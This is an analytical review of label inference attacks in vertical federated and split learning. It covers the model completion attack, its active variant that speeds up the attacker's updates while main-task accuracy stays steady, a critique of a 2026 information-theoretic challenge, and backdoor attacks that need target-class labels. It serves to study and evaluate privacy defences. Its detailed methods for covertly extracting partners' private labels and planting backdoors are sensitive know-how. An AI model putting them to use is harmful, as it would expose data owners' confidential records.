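With 40 known labels, the attack correctly labelled 80.2% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training records. The figure given earlier for the same dataset and number of labels was 69.8%, so accuracy evidently varies between experiments.

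On new photographs, the attacker scored 63.0% and the joint model 82.8%. The attacker's 80.2% was measured on different records, so it doesn't show that the attacker has nearly the whole model. One way to compare the six datasets is to divide the attacker's gain over chance on new records by the joint model's gain. The result ranges from 54% on CIFAR-100 to 87% on Yahoo Answers, if 50% is the right chance level for Criteo.

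The drop from training records to new ones is 17 to 20 points on the three photograph datasets and at most one point on the other datasets. The networks trained on photographs may again have partly memorised their training images. The type of network can't be the whole explanation, because the breast tissue experiment also used ResNet-18 and shows almost no drop.

The relevant column depends on what the attacker wants. A partner that wants to learn about the insurer's existing customers would get the accuracy for training records, while one that wants to set up a competing service would get the lower accuracy for new records.

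### The class balance of the Criteo sample

The 68% on Criteo means little without the share of clicks in the sample, which Fu and colleagues do not report. They drew 100,000 records at random from seven days of advertising data. According to Criteo's notes on the data, the company had already removed some clicks and some non-clicks at different rates, so the records do not have the click rate of real advertising. Non-clicks seem to have remained in the majority, since *Label Leakage and Protection from Forward Embedding in Vertical Federated Learning* had to discard some of them to obtain samples with 45% to 50% clicks. If clicks made up less than about 32% of Fu and colleagues' sample, always answering "no click" would have been more accurate than the attack.

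The joint model's score suggests otherwise. It scored only 71.3%, and it would be odd for a model trained on 80,000 labelled records to do worse than a constant prediction. As a further check, the joint model in *Label Leakage and Protection from Forward Embedding* reached an AUC of about 0.78 on near-balanced samples. If the scores of the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, that AUC corresponds to an accuracy of about 71% on a balanced sample. On a sample with one click in four, the same model would reach about 78%, mostly by predicting "no click".

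Judging by the scores, Fu and colleagues probably used a roughly balanced sample, which would put their attack about 18 points above chance. However, this doesn't fit well with their description of the sample as random.

Results on "Criteo" also need checking, because the name can refer to different datasets. *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* (2022) used a much larger release from the same company, in which about 97% of the records are non-clicks, so the chance level there is about 97%.

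### More labels

Fu and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with different numbers of known labels, spread evenly over the ten classes:

| Known labels | Training records | New records |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.5% | 52.4% |
| 20 | 70.8% | 55.4% |
| 40 | 80.2% | 63.0% |
| 120 | 84.1% | 63.1% |
| 320 | 85.4% | 63.9% |

The attack reached 65.5% with one labelled example of each class. Increasing the number of labels from 10 to 40 added about 15 points on training records and 11 on new ones, while increasing it from 40 to 320 added only 5 and 1. An attacker who has to pay for labels would do well to stop at about 40.

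The plateau on new records suggests that beyond forty labels, performance is limited by either the half photograph or what the bottom model extracts from it. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations or show how much the joint training contributed. Fu and colleagues tested that contribution with an untrained bottom model, and Liu, Xu and colleagues re-examined it in 2026.

### Fewer features, more parties and shallower bottom models

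Fu and colleagues shuffled the 8,192 Criteo feature positions and gave the attacker different fractions of them. With 12.5%, the attacker could hardly infer labels. With more than 35%, its accuracy on training records was above 65%. For each fraction, they also trained a classifier on the attacker's features with all the true labels, as an upper bound, and the attack was always less accurate. They found the same pattern in a longer version of the paper, on small photographs from 200 classes, where the attacker had a vertical strip of each image.

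Dividing features by shuffled position, however, differs from how real partners hold them. Hashing scatters the possible values of each original feature over the list, so an attacker with an eighth of the positions sees some values of almost every feature. A real partner holds whole features. It might have the one that best predicts clicks, or several that don't help predict them, and the percentage alone would not show which.

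The number of parties matters for a similar reason. Fu and colleagues divided the breast tissue data evenly among two to ten parties and used the active variant of the attack, described below. The attacker's F1 score stayed above 0.70 with up to eight parties and fell to 0.64 with ten, still well above the chance level of 0.44. The decline makes sense because, with more parties, the attacker holds less data and the top model relies less on any one bottom model.

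A partner can partly undo this by secretly adding features that belong to other parties. For example, a bank and a finance company may both know their customers' incomes but have agreed that only one of them will supply the figure. In the ten-party experiment, adding two such features raised the attacker's F1 score from 0.64 to 0.76. The attacker must already have the features, and using them breaks the agreement.

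In the longer paper, Fu and colleagues also moved the cut layer while keeping the total number of layers fixed. Putting more layers on the attacker's side improved the attack. With one of 23 layers, the active variant reached about 18% accuracy on CIFAR-10, not far above the 10% expected by chance. On Criteo, one of six layers was enough for about 63%.

Fu and colleagues attribute the contrast to Criteo being the easier task, but elsewhere in the paper they count it among the harder ones. A better explanation may be that one layer can already extract useful information from a list of advertising features, whereas a single layer of an image network responds mainly to edges and patches of colour.

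### The active variant

An attacker willing to interfere with training can try to make the joint model depend more on the attacker's features. The obvious way is to increase $\eta$, the learning rate of its bottom model. If the attacker's embeddings become informative sooner than the other parties' embeddings, the top model will learn to rely on them. But if the learning rate is too high, the updates overshoot and the parameters oscillate without settling.

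Fu and colleagues' solution adapts the step for each parameter separately. The attacker keeps a velocity for every parameter of its bottom model, which is a running average with a weight of 0.9 on the previous value and 0.1 on the new gradient. It compares the new velocity with the last one:

$$r = 1 + \frac{v_{\text{new}}}{v_{\text{last}}}, \qquad \text{limited to } 1 \le r \le 5$$

It then multiplies the new velocity by $r$ before updating the parameter. If the velocity has not changed, $r$ is 2 and the parameter moves twice as far. If the velocity has changed sign, the parameter has probably overshot. The formula then gives a number below 1, which the attacker replaces with 1, so the step has its ordinary size. (The published pseudocode multiplies the last velocity instead of the new one. Since $r$ is at least 1, that velocity could never shrink or change sign, so this is presumably a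 misprint. The accompanying text describes the version given here.)

The attacker still sends the true outputs of its bottom model as embeddings, and the active party cannot directly see the attacker's step size. After training, the attacker completes the model as before. The arrows in the table go from the ordinary attack to the active variant, except in the last column, where they go from the joint model without interference to the joint model with interference.

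| Dataset | Attack, training records | Attack, new records | Joint model, new records |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.2% → 84.8% | 63.0% → 63.4% | 82.8% → 81.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (top-5) | 62.7% → 67.3% | 43.2% → 47.0% | 75.1% → 75.0% |
| CINIC-10 | 72.1% → 78.2% | 54.4% → 60.0% | 73.7% → 74.0% |
| Yahoo Answers | 63.4% → 64.2% | 63.7% → 64.2% | 71.7% → 71.2% |
| Criteo | 68.3% → 68.8% | 67.9% → 68.3% | 71.3% → 71.3% |
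| Breast tissue (F1) | 0.761 → 0.782 | 0.752 → 0.767 | 0.834 → 0.850 |

The gain on training records was about 5 to 6 points for photographs and less than one point for text and advertising. Fu and colleagues give no error margins, so the smallest gains may be noise. Main task accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 points and rose slightly on two datasets, so an active party monitoring it would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

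The interference seems to help most when the attacker has few features. With 12.5% of the Criteo positions, the ordinary attack almost failed, while the active variant reached about 60%.

Fu and colleagues applied GradCAM, which highlights the regions of an image that most affect a prediction, to the CIFAR-10 model. With the active variant, the highlighted regions moved towards the left half of the image, which the attacker held. A two-dimensional plot of the attacker's embeddings also showed the classes more clearly separated on CIFAR-10, but only slightly more so on Criteo, consistent with the scores.

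A further test in the longer paper supports this account of the mechanism. Fu and colleagues let the honest party use the same accelerated updates, which removed the attacker's speed advantage. On CIFAR-100, the attacker's accuracy on training records fell from 67.3% to 60.8%, below the ordinary attack's 62.7%. The advantage over the ordinary attack also disappeared on Criteo and on the breast tissue images. On CINIC-10, the attacker kept most of its advantage, scoring 76.4% against the ordinary attack's 72.1%, so being faster than the other party cannot be the only source of the gain. Fu and colleagues treat the test as a failed defence because labels still leaked on every dataset, although it did remove the active variant's extra gain on half of them.

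### Using inferred labels to infer something else

In the breast cancer experiment mentioned earlier, the attacker wanted to infer each tumour's average radius as well as its diagnosis. The training set covered 426 of the patients. The attacker held 15 measurements of each tumour and the honest party held 16 others, but neither party's measurements included the radius. The attacker knew the diagnosis of 40 training patients and the radius for 40.

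The joint model diagnosed 95.1% of new patients correctly. The attacker inferred the training patients' diagnoses by model completion, then trained a separate model to predict the radius. Adding the inferred diagnosis to the attacker's own 15 measurements produced the rise from 64% to 72% reported earlier, or about 34 more patients.

Fu and colleagues do not say how they divided the continuous radius into classes, so the chance level is unknown. The 8-point gain is therefore easier to interpret than either accuracy.

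The inferred diagnosis helped even though the attacker computed it from the same 15 measurements, because the attacker also used the 40 known diagnoses and a bottom model trained against the labels of all 426 patients. It summarised the measurements in a way that the attacker could not have learned from 40 known radii. How far this applies to other data is unclear, because the known diagnoses covered 9% of the training set, a far larger share than in the six main experiments, and tumour size is closely tied to malignancy. An insurer's risk label might be much less useful for predicting any one of the clinic's measurements.

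### Variants since 2022

Model completion has become a standard test for defences. *KDk* (2024), for instance, tests its defence against the ordinary and active versions of model completion, and against direct label inference. SecretFlow's *SplitRec*, a Chinese-language tutorial for a framework that supports split learning, shows how to run both versions of model completion. It combines a new head, a little labelled data and the modified MixMatch, as the original attack did.

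*A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) sorts the ways of inferring labels from embeddings into three groups: measuring how close an embedding is to known examples, clustering the embeddings, and transfer learning, which reuses a model trained for another purpose. Model completion fits best in the last group because it starts from a network trained to serve the active party.

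*A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a setting in which the parties split a pre-trained language model and fine-tune it together on private data. The survey argues that using a randomly initialised head often misleads the attack. Chen and colleagues proposed using the last layers of the original pre-trained model instead. Fine-tuning usually changes a large model's parameters only a little, so these layers should resemble the ones that the label holder keeps private.

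This gives the attacker a much better starting point, provided it can get the original model. It should work best when the private layers still predict words, as they did in the original model. If the label holder has added a new layer to sort customers into risk classes, the public model has no counterpart to it, and the attacker presumably still needs labelled examples for that layer.

The survey also describes a remedy for overfitting, which happens when the attacker's added layers memorise the auxiliary records and learn little that carries over to others. The SDAR attack randomly changes some of the labels during training. Memorising the examples would then mean memorising the errors too, so training favours the broader pattern. SDAR does this in U-shaped split learning, where the party with the data keeps the first and last layers and another party runs the middle.

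The same survey reports that gradient-matching attacks work mainly when the label holder's part of the network is shallow, for example a single layer. Model completion does not have to reproduce these private layers, but Fu and colleagues' experiments with the cut layer show that it also becomes less effective when the label holder has more of the network.

On tabular data, the enumeration attack by Jiang and colleagues needs no labelled records but has to train many candidate models. Model completion trains only one model regardless of the number of classes, so having forty labels can also save a lot of computation.

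Fu and colleagues left for future work graph neural networks, which learn from both records and the connections between them. *Label Inference Attacks against Node-level Vertical Federated GNNs* (2023) introduced an attack on these networks called BlindSage. The task was to classify the nodes of a graph, such as the people in a social network. BlindSage uses no prior knowledge of the labels, yet it reached 100% accuracy in most of the cases tested. Jiang and colleagues also describe an attack by Qiu and colleagues on graphs held by the active party. The attack infers relations connected with the labels, but assumes the attacker can query the joint model and see its predictions.

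In the BlindSage experiments, success depended most on how well the attacker approximated the active party's model. Fu and colleagues' attacker does not try to approximate that model. Its head starts with random weights and is trained on a few dozen labelled examples and its own predictions, so the attack can only work well if the attacker's embeddings already separate the classes.

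## Whether the trained bottom model has learnt the labels

The wearable company's embeddings might separate high-risk customers from low-risk ones because the bottom model learnt the difference from the insurer's gradients. But the two groups' activity data might also already differ, in which case almost any sensible summary of the data would separate them. If the separation comes mostly from the gradients, joint training reveals the insurer's labels. But if it comes mostly from the activity data, the wearable company could have guessed the labels nearly as well from its own records and a few dozen known labels, without joining the training.

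Memorisation complicates this because a network can store details of the records it trained on. The bottom model may therefore classify a past customer correctly even when that customer's activity data would not justify it. An attack's accuracy on training records can come partly from the attacker's own features and labels, partly from general patterns that joint training added to the bottom model, and partly from what the model retained about individual records.

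### The attack with an untrained bottom model

Fu and colleagues ran a control experiment on CIFAR-10. The attacker used the same image halves, network, known labels and semi-supervised training as in model completion. The only difference was that its bottom model started from random parameters instead of those learnt in joint training.

| Known labels | Trained bottom model, training records | Untrained, training records | Trained bottom model, new records | Untrained, new records |
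|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.5% | 11.6% | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| 20 | 70.8% | 11.9% | 55.4% | 11.7% |
| 40 | 80.2% | 17.0% | 63.0% | 16.8% |
| 120 | 84.1% | 18.7% | 63.1% | 18.5% |
| 320 | 85.4% | 32.9% | 63.9% | 32.2% |

With one label per class, the untrained attacker was barely better than guessing, which would give 10% accuracy. With 320 labels, it reached about half the accuracy that the trained attacker reached with 10 labels. The trained parameters make a large difference on this dataset, the only one for which Fu and colleagues report the comparison.

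### What the model retains about its training records

The same experiment helps to isolate memorisation. With the trained bottom model, the attacker did 13 to 22 points better on training photographs than on new ones. With the untrained one, the gap was never more than 0.7 points. Both attackers fine-tuned on the same unlabelled training photographs, so fine-tuning alone probably did not cause the gap. (An attacker that is right 17% of the time has learnt so little that a gap might not show, so this is not quite conclusive.)

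Joint training is the more likely cause, and in joint training the bottom model learns only from a gradient that depends on the labels. A model that had learnt only the visual content of photographs should label new pictures of dogs about as well as those in the training set. The gap is therefore fairly direct evidence that the bottom model retains label information.

Subtracting the columns from one another gives a rough breakdown of the attacker's accuracy on training records, in percentage points:

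| Known labels | Chance | Features and known labels alone | Added by joint training, also works on new records | Works only on training records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 1.4 | 41.0 | 13.2 |
| 40 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 46.2 | 17.2 |
| 320 | 10.0 | 22.2 | 31.7 | 21.5 |

This breakdown doesn't fully separate the causes, because good embeddings make each label more useful, and the attacker can learn from extra labels some of what joint training would otherwise have supplied. Still, the values in the last column are substantial in every row.

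When Liu and Lyu clustered CIFAR-100 embeddings, the gap was much wider, at 55 points. Their attacker held nearly the whole network, so it presumably also held nearly everything the network had memorised.

The text, advertising and breast tissue experiments show no such gap, and so no sign of memorisation. I put less weight on the breast tissue result, though. Each patient supplied several image patches, and Fu and colleagues describe using 80% of the patches for training and the rest for testing. If they divided the data by patch and not by patient, many of the test patches came from patients whose tissue was also in the training set.

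### A fairer control

A comparison with random parameters is a weak test of whether the bottom model has learnt the labels. An untrained image network cannot usefully detect even edges and textures, and joint training teaches it to do this along with whatever is specific to the labels. But the attacker could train a network to detect edges and textures on its own. It has 50,000 half photographs and could use self-supervised learning, which trains a network on unlabelled records by giving it a task whose answer is already in the data. A common task is to recognise that two altered copies came from the same photograph. The attacker could also download an image network that someone else has trained.

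The fine-tuning method was also weaker than it could have been. Berthelot and colleagues, who invented MixMatch, reported an error rate of about 11% on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels and no bottom model from joint training. The untrained attacker in the control had 320 labels and was wrong about two thirds of the time. It saw only half of each photograph, which must explain part of the difference. But Fu and colleagues had also removed the altered copies of images from MixMatch for both attackers, which probably hurt the untrained attacker more because its network started from scratch.

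The control shows that jointly trained parameters are much better than random ones. But before inviting a partner, the insurer would want to know whether they are much better than what a competent attacker could produce alone, and the control doesn't show that.

A better experiment would run the attack three times with the same half photographs, labels, inference head and fine-tuning, but with a bottom model that starts from random parameters in one run, from self-supervised training on the attacker's own photographs in another, and from joint training in the third. The difference between the self-supervised and jointly trained results would be a much better estimate of how much joint training revealed about the active party's labels. The two papers that come closest to this experiment were written for other purposes.

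In *HASSLE*, He and Chang (2025) train the attacker's bottom model by self-supervision on the attacker's own records, reasoning that a better encoder makes the classes easier to separate. They do this before joint training to give the attacker more influence over the joint model, whereas the control would need self-supervision in place of joint training.

*A Hybrid Self-Supervised Learning Framework for Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) is closer. Each party pre-trains its model on all of its own records and 20% of the matched ones. The parties then train together on just 200 matched, labelled records, and an honest-but-curious passive party tries to infer the labels. With so few labels in the joint training, much of what the bottom model can do must come from pre-training. But the parties also send part of their models to a server for aggregation, so the attacker isn't working alone. The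 paper tests whether its whole training method balances privacy and accuracy better than other methods do, and that comparison would not separate the effect of self-supervision from the effect of labels.

I suspect the result would depend a lot on the data. Self-supervised learning works well on photographs, where the 54-point difference in the control could shrink considerably. The benefit to a retailer of applying it to a table of purchases is less obvious.

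### The challenge to the embedding-label assumption

Model completion relies on the assumption that a well-trained bottom model produces embeddings that correspond closely to the labels. Liu, Xu and colleagues call this the embedding-label assumption. Attacks that cluster embeddings rely on it too, as does the two-class attack in *Label Leakage and Protection from Forward Embedding in Vertical Federated Learning*, whose attacker has no information about the label of any particular record. That attacker may choose the depth and width of its own network to make the embeddings reveal more about the labels, as long as they have the length the top model expects.

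In March 2026, Liu, Xu and colleagues argued that this assumption is misleading. Their argument uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(T;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid T)$$

Here $Y$ is the label and $T$ is the output of some layer. $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing $T$, and $H(Y\mid T)$ is the uncertainty that remains after. With ten equally common classes, $H(Y)$ is about 3.32 bits, so the mutual information between $T$ and the label ranges from 0, when $T$ reveals nothing about the class, to 3.32 bits, when $T$ reveals it completely.

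Their case has three premises:

- Layers in the top model have far more mutual information with the labels than layers in the bottom models. Liu, Xu and colleagues call this "model compensation", and take it to mean that bottom models mainly extract features while the top model learns to map those features to labels.
- The mutual information in each bottom model falls as more parties join.
- Attacks on embeddings fail when the task no longer matches the way the features naturally group, even though the joint model still performs well.

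They conclude that these attacks appear to succeed mostly because of a coincidence in the datasets. People built MNIST to contain ten kinds of digit and then trained networks to recognise the same ten kinds, so a network that learns only the shapes will produce ten groups that match the labels.

The measurements about layers and parties give the argument only limited support. The top model receives every party's embeddings, so it should have more information about the label than any one bottom model has, but an attacker needs only enough to guess well. When more parties divide a photograph, each party has less information about what the photograph shows, whatever its model has learnt.

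Measuring how much a bottom model has learnt requires comparing its performance with the best its own features allow, as Fu and colleagues did with their upper bound on Criteo.

The challenge also doesn't apply to every label inference attack. Where the server only sums the parties' outputs, the attacker reads labels from the signs of the gradients, and Liu, Xu and colleagues found that this attack was virtually unaffected. But they got very low accuracy from clustering gradients, even on MNIST. Liu and Lyu had reported at least 99.9% on MNIST, in experiments where one party held the whole image. That difference may matter, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, and I don't know of an explanation that does.

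### Why completion scored 30% on CIFAR-10 and not 80%

The result that looks strongest against model completion is its 29.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in experiments by Liu, Xu and colleagues. In 2022, Fu and colleagues reported 80.2%, but only 63.0% on new photographs. If Liu, Xu and colleagues scored the attack on new photographs, their result should be compared with the 63.0%, which still leaves a gap of 33 points.

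Much of the gap probably comes from the joint models. The 2022 model classified 82.8% of new photographs correctly, and the 2026 model only 60.5%. An attacker can hardly extract a good classifier from part of a model that is itself inaccurate. To adjust for this, the table again divides the attacker's gain over chance by the joint model's.

| Experiment on CIFAR-10 | Joint model | Completion attack | Attacker's share of the joint model's gain |
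|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, new records | 82.8% | 63.0% | 73% |
| Liu, Xu and colleagues, cut at the fifth-last layer | 60.5% | 29.6% | 39% |
| Liu, Xu and colleagues, cut at the second-last layer | 60.5% | 43.2% | 66% |

The 29.6% seems to come from the cut position that was worst for the attacker. Liu, Xu and colleagues tried four positions, and the clustering scores in their main experiment are identical to those for the earliest, a cut at the fifth-last layer. With the cut at the second-last layer, the attacker's share of the gain was 66%, not far below the 73% from 2022.

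Counted from the output end, the 2022 cut may have been in the same place as the earliest of these, because the top model in 2022 had four layers and a cut at the fifth-last layer also leaves four above it. But the attacker in 2022 had an entire 18-layer ResNet below the cut. When Liu, Xu and colleagues varied the depth, the whole network had between 10 and 18 layers. A ten-layer network cut at the fifth-last layer leaves the attacker with six layers.

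The number of known labels is a less likely explanation, because Fu and colleagues' attacker labelled 52.4% of new photographs correctly with only one label per class. How the features were divided could matter more, since an attacker with a less informative part of each photograph would do worse however good its network was.

The low score suggests that completion depends heavily on the network and on where the parties divide it. It is only weak evidence that bottom models don't learn about labels, because in the same set of experiments completion scored 93.9% on MNIST, where the joint model scored 97.1%.

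### The proof that information rises with depth

Liu, Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that mutual information with the labels increases from each layer to the next, through the bottom model and then the top model. I don't think this is right, though it would give their measurements a theoretical basis if it were.

Let $X$ be the attacker's features and $T$ the output of a layer in its bottom model. The chain rule for mutual information gives two ways of writing what $X$ and $T$ together reveal about the label:

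$$I(X;Y) + I(T;Y\mid X) = I(T;Y) + I(X;Y\mid T)$$

The term $I(T;Y\mid X)$ is what $T$ adds about the label for someone who already has $X$, and $I(X;Y\mid T)$ is what $X$ adds for someone who already has $T$. Liu, Xu and colleagues assume that the label is independent of the features given the layer's output, which makes $I(X;Y\mid T)$ zero. That leaves

$$I(T;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(T;Y\mid X)$$

Mutual information can't be negative, so they conclude that $T$ has at least as much information about the label as $X$ does. They then repeat the argument for each pair of neighbouring layers.

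The trouble is that the network computes $T$ from $X$. Anyone who has the features and the bottom model can work out $T$, so $T$ adds nothing, and $I(T;Y\mid X)$ is also zero. Their equation then becomes

$$I(T;Y) = I(X;Y)$$

Under their own assumption, in other words, the information stays exactly the same from layer to layer. Without the assumption, the chain rule gives

$$I(T;Y) = I(X;Y) - I(X;Y\mid T)$$

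and the information can only stay the same or fall. This is the data-processing inequality, which holds because no calculation on a set of data can add information about something outside the data. Some networks switch off random units during training, but this doesn't help, because the random choices have nothing to do with the label.

Although the labels shaped the network's parameters, $T$ is still a function of $X$, because the parameters are the same for every record once training is over. The inequality also holds if the network memorises its training data. If every training photograph is different, each one identifies its record and so determines the label within the training set. The features therefore already contain all the information about the training labels, and memorisation only makes it accessible.

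For the top model, Liu, Xu and colleagues cite the data-processing inequality directly, but in the wrong direction. Each layer of the top model takes the previous layer's output as its input, so its own output can't contain more information about the true label than that input does. The direction they give would make sense if $Y$ were the joint model's own prediction, which the network computes from the last layer.

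The step that connects the bottom models to the top model is sounder. One party's embedding can't reveal more about the label than all the parties' embeddings together:

$$I(T^k;Y) \le I(T^1,\dots,T^K;Y)$$

If the top model's first layer loses none of this information, it has at least as much information about the labels as any single bottom model. This is only because the insurer's top model also receives the clinic's embeddings, so the inequality would hold even if every bottom model had learnt as much about the labels as its features allowed.

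### Information that is easier to extract

The measurements could still be correct even though the proof fails, because depth can make the same information easier to use. Suppose the only feature is a number from 1 to 4, each equally common, and the label is whether the number is odd or even. The feature determines the label, so it carries the full 1 bit of information about it, but a classifier that can only apply one cut-off gets at most three of the four numbers right. If a layer first turns odd numbers into 0 and even numbers into 1, the information is still 1 bit, but the same classifier is now always right.

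The layer also reduces the number of labels an attacker needs. An attacker who treats each number as a separate case needs four labelled examples before the layer but only two after it.

This better describes what joint training does for model completion. The photographs always contained enough information to tell cats from dogs, but the untrained control showed that forty labels were not enough to extract it from raw pixels. Estimates of mutual information are similarly limited, because they come from a finite number of records and in practice tend to miss complex relationships that involve many dimensions at once. An estimate can therefore rise from one layer to the next while the true mutual information stays the same or falls.

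Read this way, the measurements support a modest version of the claim by Liu, Xu and colleagues, that labels become easier to extract towards the output and that an early cut leaves the attacker with less accessible information. But they don't support the claim that bottom models learn features instead of labels, because if labels become easier to extract as data passes through the bottom model, that model is partly separating the classes.

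### Giving the features a different task

Liu, Xu and colleagues tested the remaining premise with an experiment designed to separate learning features from learning labels. They defined three new tasks for each of five datasets, each task with fewer classes than the one before. For MNIST, the last task was to classify digits as odd or even. For CIFAR-10, the first task merged the ten classes into five pairs: airplanes with ships, automobiles with trucks, birds with frogs, cats with dogs, and deer with horses.

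They trained joint models on the new tasks, kept main task accuracy within about two points of the original, and repeated both attacks. On MNIST, the published completion scores fall from 93.9% on the original task to 47.1%, 27.3% and 18.7%. The joint model's accuracy stays at about 97%, so the attack appears to collapse.

However, these are not ordinary accuracies. A two-class task is easier to guess than a ten-class one, so Liu, Xu and colleagues adjusted for chance. They divided the attacker's accuracy by the chance level of the new task and multiplied it by the chance level of the original. If the original task has $K$ equally common classes, the new one has $k$, and the attacker's raw accuracy is $a$, the adjusted score is

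$$s = \frac{a}{1/k}\times\frac{1}{K} = a\,\frac{k}{K}$$

In their example, an attacker that gets 40% on odd-or-even scores 8%, which is correctly below the 10% that guessing would get. But an attacker that gets every digit right scores only 20%, so the 18.66% reported for the odd-or-even task corresponds to a raw accuracy of 93.3%, almost the same as on the original task.

The published scores must be adjusted ones. If the attacker had been right about only 18.66% of odd-or-even labels, it could have reversed all its answers and been right 81% of the time. Liu, Xu and colleagues name SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs) as datasets on which attacks fell below guessing. If 18.66% were a raw score, MNIST would have been a much more dramatic example than either. The main task accuracies next to these scores are not adjusted, since 97% on a two-class task would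 be impossible on the adjusted scale, so the 97% and the 19% are on different scales.

The next table converts the scores for the two new tasks. The last column again divides the attacker's gain over chance by the joint model's.

| Task | Attack | Published score | Highest possible score | Raw accuracy | Chance level | Share of the joint model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten digits | Completion | 93.9% | 100% | 93.9% | 10% | 96% |
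| MNIST, odd or even | Completion | 18.7% | 20% | 93.3% | 50% | 91% |
| MNIST, ten digits | Clustering | 85.5% | 100% | 85.5% | 10% | 87% |
| MNIST, odd or even | Clustering | 17.0% | 20% | 85.0% | 50% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | Completion | 29.6% | 100% | 29.6% | 10% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, five pairs | Completion | 23.5% | 50% | 47.0% | 20% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | Clustering | 18.7% | 100% | 18.7% | 10% | 17% |
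| CIFAR-10, five pairs | Clustering | 17.3% | 50% | 34.6% | 20% | 36% |

Relative to the joint model, the attacks got somewhat worse on MNIST, though they were still accurate, and better on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 improvement may be overstated. Five classes should be easier for the joint model too, so holding its accuracy at about 60% presumably meant using a less well-trained model, which makes the attack's relative accuracy look higher. Still, the attack's raw accuracy was 47%, compared with 20% for chance, so the new task does not seem to have made it fail.

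Liu, Xu and colleagues support their reading by showing that attack scores and the mutual information between features and labels fall together across the new tasks. But both would fall even if the features determined every label and the attacker never made a mistake. Mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty about the label, which is 3.32 bits for ten equally common classes, 2.32 for five and 1 for two. Merging classes lowers this limit, and also lowers the highest possible attack score.

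The odd-or-even result may be evidence against their conclusion. Odd digits don't look alike. A 3 looks more like an 8 than a 1, and a 9 looks more like a 4 than a 5. If the bottom model had learnt only shapes, sorting its embeddings into two groups should have mixed odd and even digits, yet the clustering attack averaged 85% raw accuracy. Assuming the attack sorted the records into one group per class, as this kind of attack normally does, the labels must have influenced how the bottom model arranged the digits.

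The results vary widely around the average, since the published spread of 4.27 points corresponds to about 21 points of raw accuracy. A spread like that could arise if the attacker swapped the "odd" and "even" labels in an occasional run. The completion result is less informative on this point, because an attacker with labelled examples of all ten digits could learn which ones are odd without using the arrangement of the embeddings.

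### What survives of the challenge

Some of the failures are real. On SVHN, the clustering score fell from 20.5% to 11.5%, 9.7% and 9.6%. The adjustment keeps the chance level at 10% regardless of the number of new classes, so clustering was no better than guessing on the last two tasks. It had not been much better to begin with, and completion stayed above chance on all three. On GTSRB, the lowest score in the two-party experiments was 4.4%, still above the roughly 2.3% that guessing would score if Liu, Xu and colleagues used all 43 kinds of sign in the dataset.

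The broader point about natural groupings also seems right, and it matters more outside the standard image datasets. An attacker can't predict a new record's label from features unrelated to it. Activity data may group customers by age or by how much they exercise, while the insurer's risk classes depend partly on what only the clinic knows. Completion could then do much worse than it does on photographs that people collected because they fall into ten recognisable classes.

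Training records are different, because memorisation could expose their labels even when the features do not predict them. To test this, one could assign labels to the training records at random and train the joint model until it had memorised them. The features would then have no general relationship to the labels, so self-supervised learning would not help the attacker. If the attacker used a few dozen of the random labels to complete its bottom model and then guessed the rest better than chance, the information could only have come from the active party's gradients.

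## What backdoor attacks assume about labels

A passive party may want to change the joint model's predictions as well as learn the labels. In a targeted backdoor attack, it secretly trains the joint model to predict a chosen target class whenever a trigger is present. The trigger is a pattern the attacker adds to its own features or embedding. With a working backdoor, the wearable company could make the insurer's model rate a high-risk applicant as low risk.

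Write $z^k$ for the attacker's normal embedding of a record, $\tilde z^k$ for its embedding with the trigger, and $t$ for the target class. The attacker wants

$$g(z^1,\dots,\tilde z^k,\dots,z^K) = t$$

whatever the record's true class, and it wants the model to keep predicting correctly when it sends $z^k$. The attack success rate measures the first aim, as the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Main task accuracy measures the second. An untargeted attack only tries to make the model wrong, so it has no target class to find.

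### Why the attacker must find the target class

An attacker who controls the training data can add a trigger to some records and change their labels to the target class. A participant in horizontal learning can do this with its own records, because it holds their labels. A passive party in the vertical setting can't relabel anything. *BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023) adds that the passive party can't change the loss function either, because the active party computes the loss.

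A passive party can still put a trigger on its own part of record $i$, but the active party compares the prediction with the true label $y_i$, so the model learns to associate the trigger with $y_i$. If the trigger were the model's only input, cross-entropy would be lowest when the predicted probabilities matched the class shares among the triggered records. If the attacker triggered 500 random records from ten equally common classes, the best prediction would be about 10% for each class, and the trigger would carry no information about the label. If 400 of the 500 belonged to the target class, the best prediction for that class would be 80%.

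The attacker therefore has to find records of the target class, but it doesn't need all of them. *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (Xuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses 1% of the training set, which on CIFAR-10 is 500 records. The target class has 5,000, so the attacker can manage with a recall of 10%, but it needs high precision, because most of the records it picks must belong to the class. Papers on label inference usually report overall accuracy, which doesn't measure precision or recall for the target class.

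Zhao and colleagues say the attack is also difficult because the attacker supplies only part of the top model's input. But unlike most backdoor attackers, this one can insert the trigger itself, because the active party requests the attacker's embeddings every time it uses the model.

### The assumptions in order of strength

Zhao and colleagues compared nine published attacks by what each assumes the attacker knows beforehand. The table uses their classifications for the main attacks and adds gradient replacement, an older method they did not include. Two different attacks are named BadVFL.

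| What the attacker starts with | Attack | How it finds more labels |
|---|---|---|
| One target-class record | VILLAIN | from gradients |
| One target-class record | BadVFL (Xuan and colleagues) | from gradients |
| One target-class record | Gradient replacement | it does not look for more |
| Several target-class records | BackSplitVFL, LMP | they do not look for more |
| Target-class knowledge, amount not specified | LFBA | from gradients |
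| Records of every class | BadVFL (Naseri and colleagues) | from embeddings |
| Records of every class | HijackVFL, one version | from embeddings |
| The model's output probabilities | HijackVFL, two versions | from embeddings |

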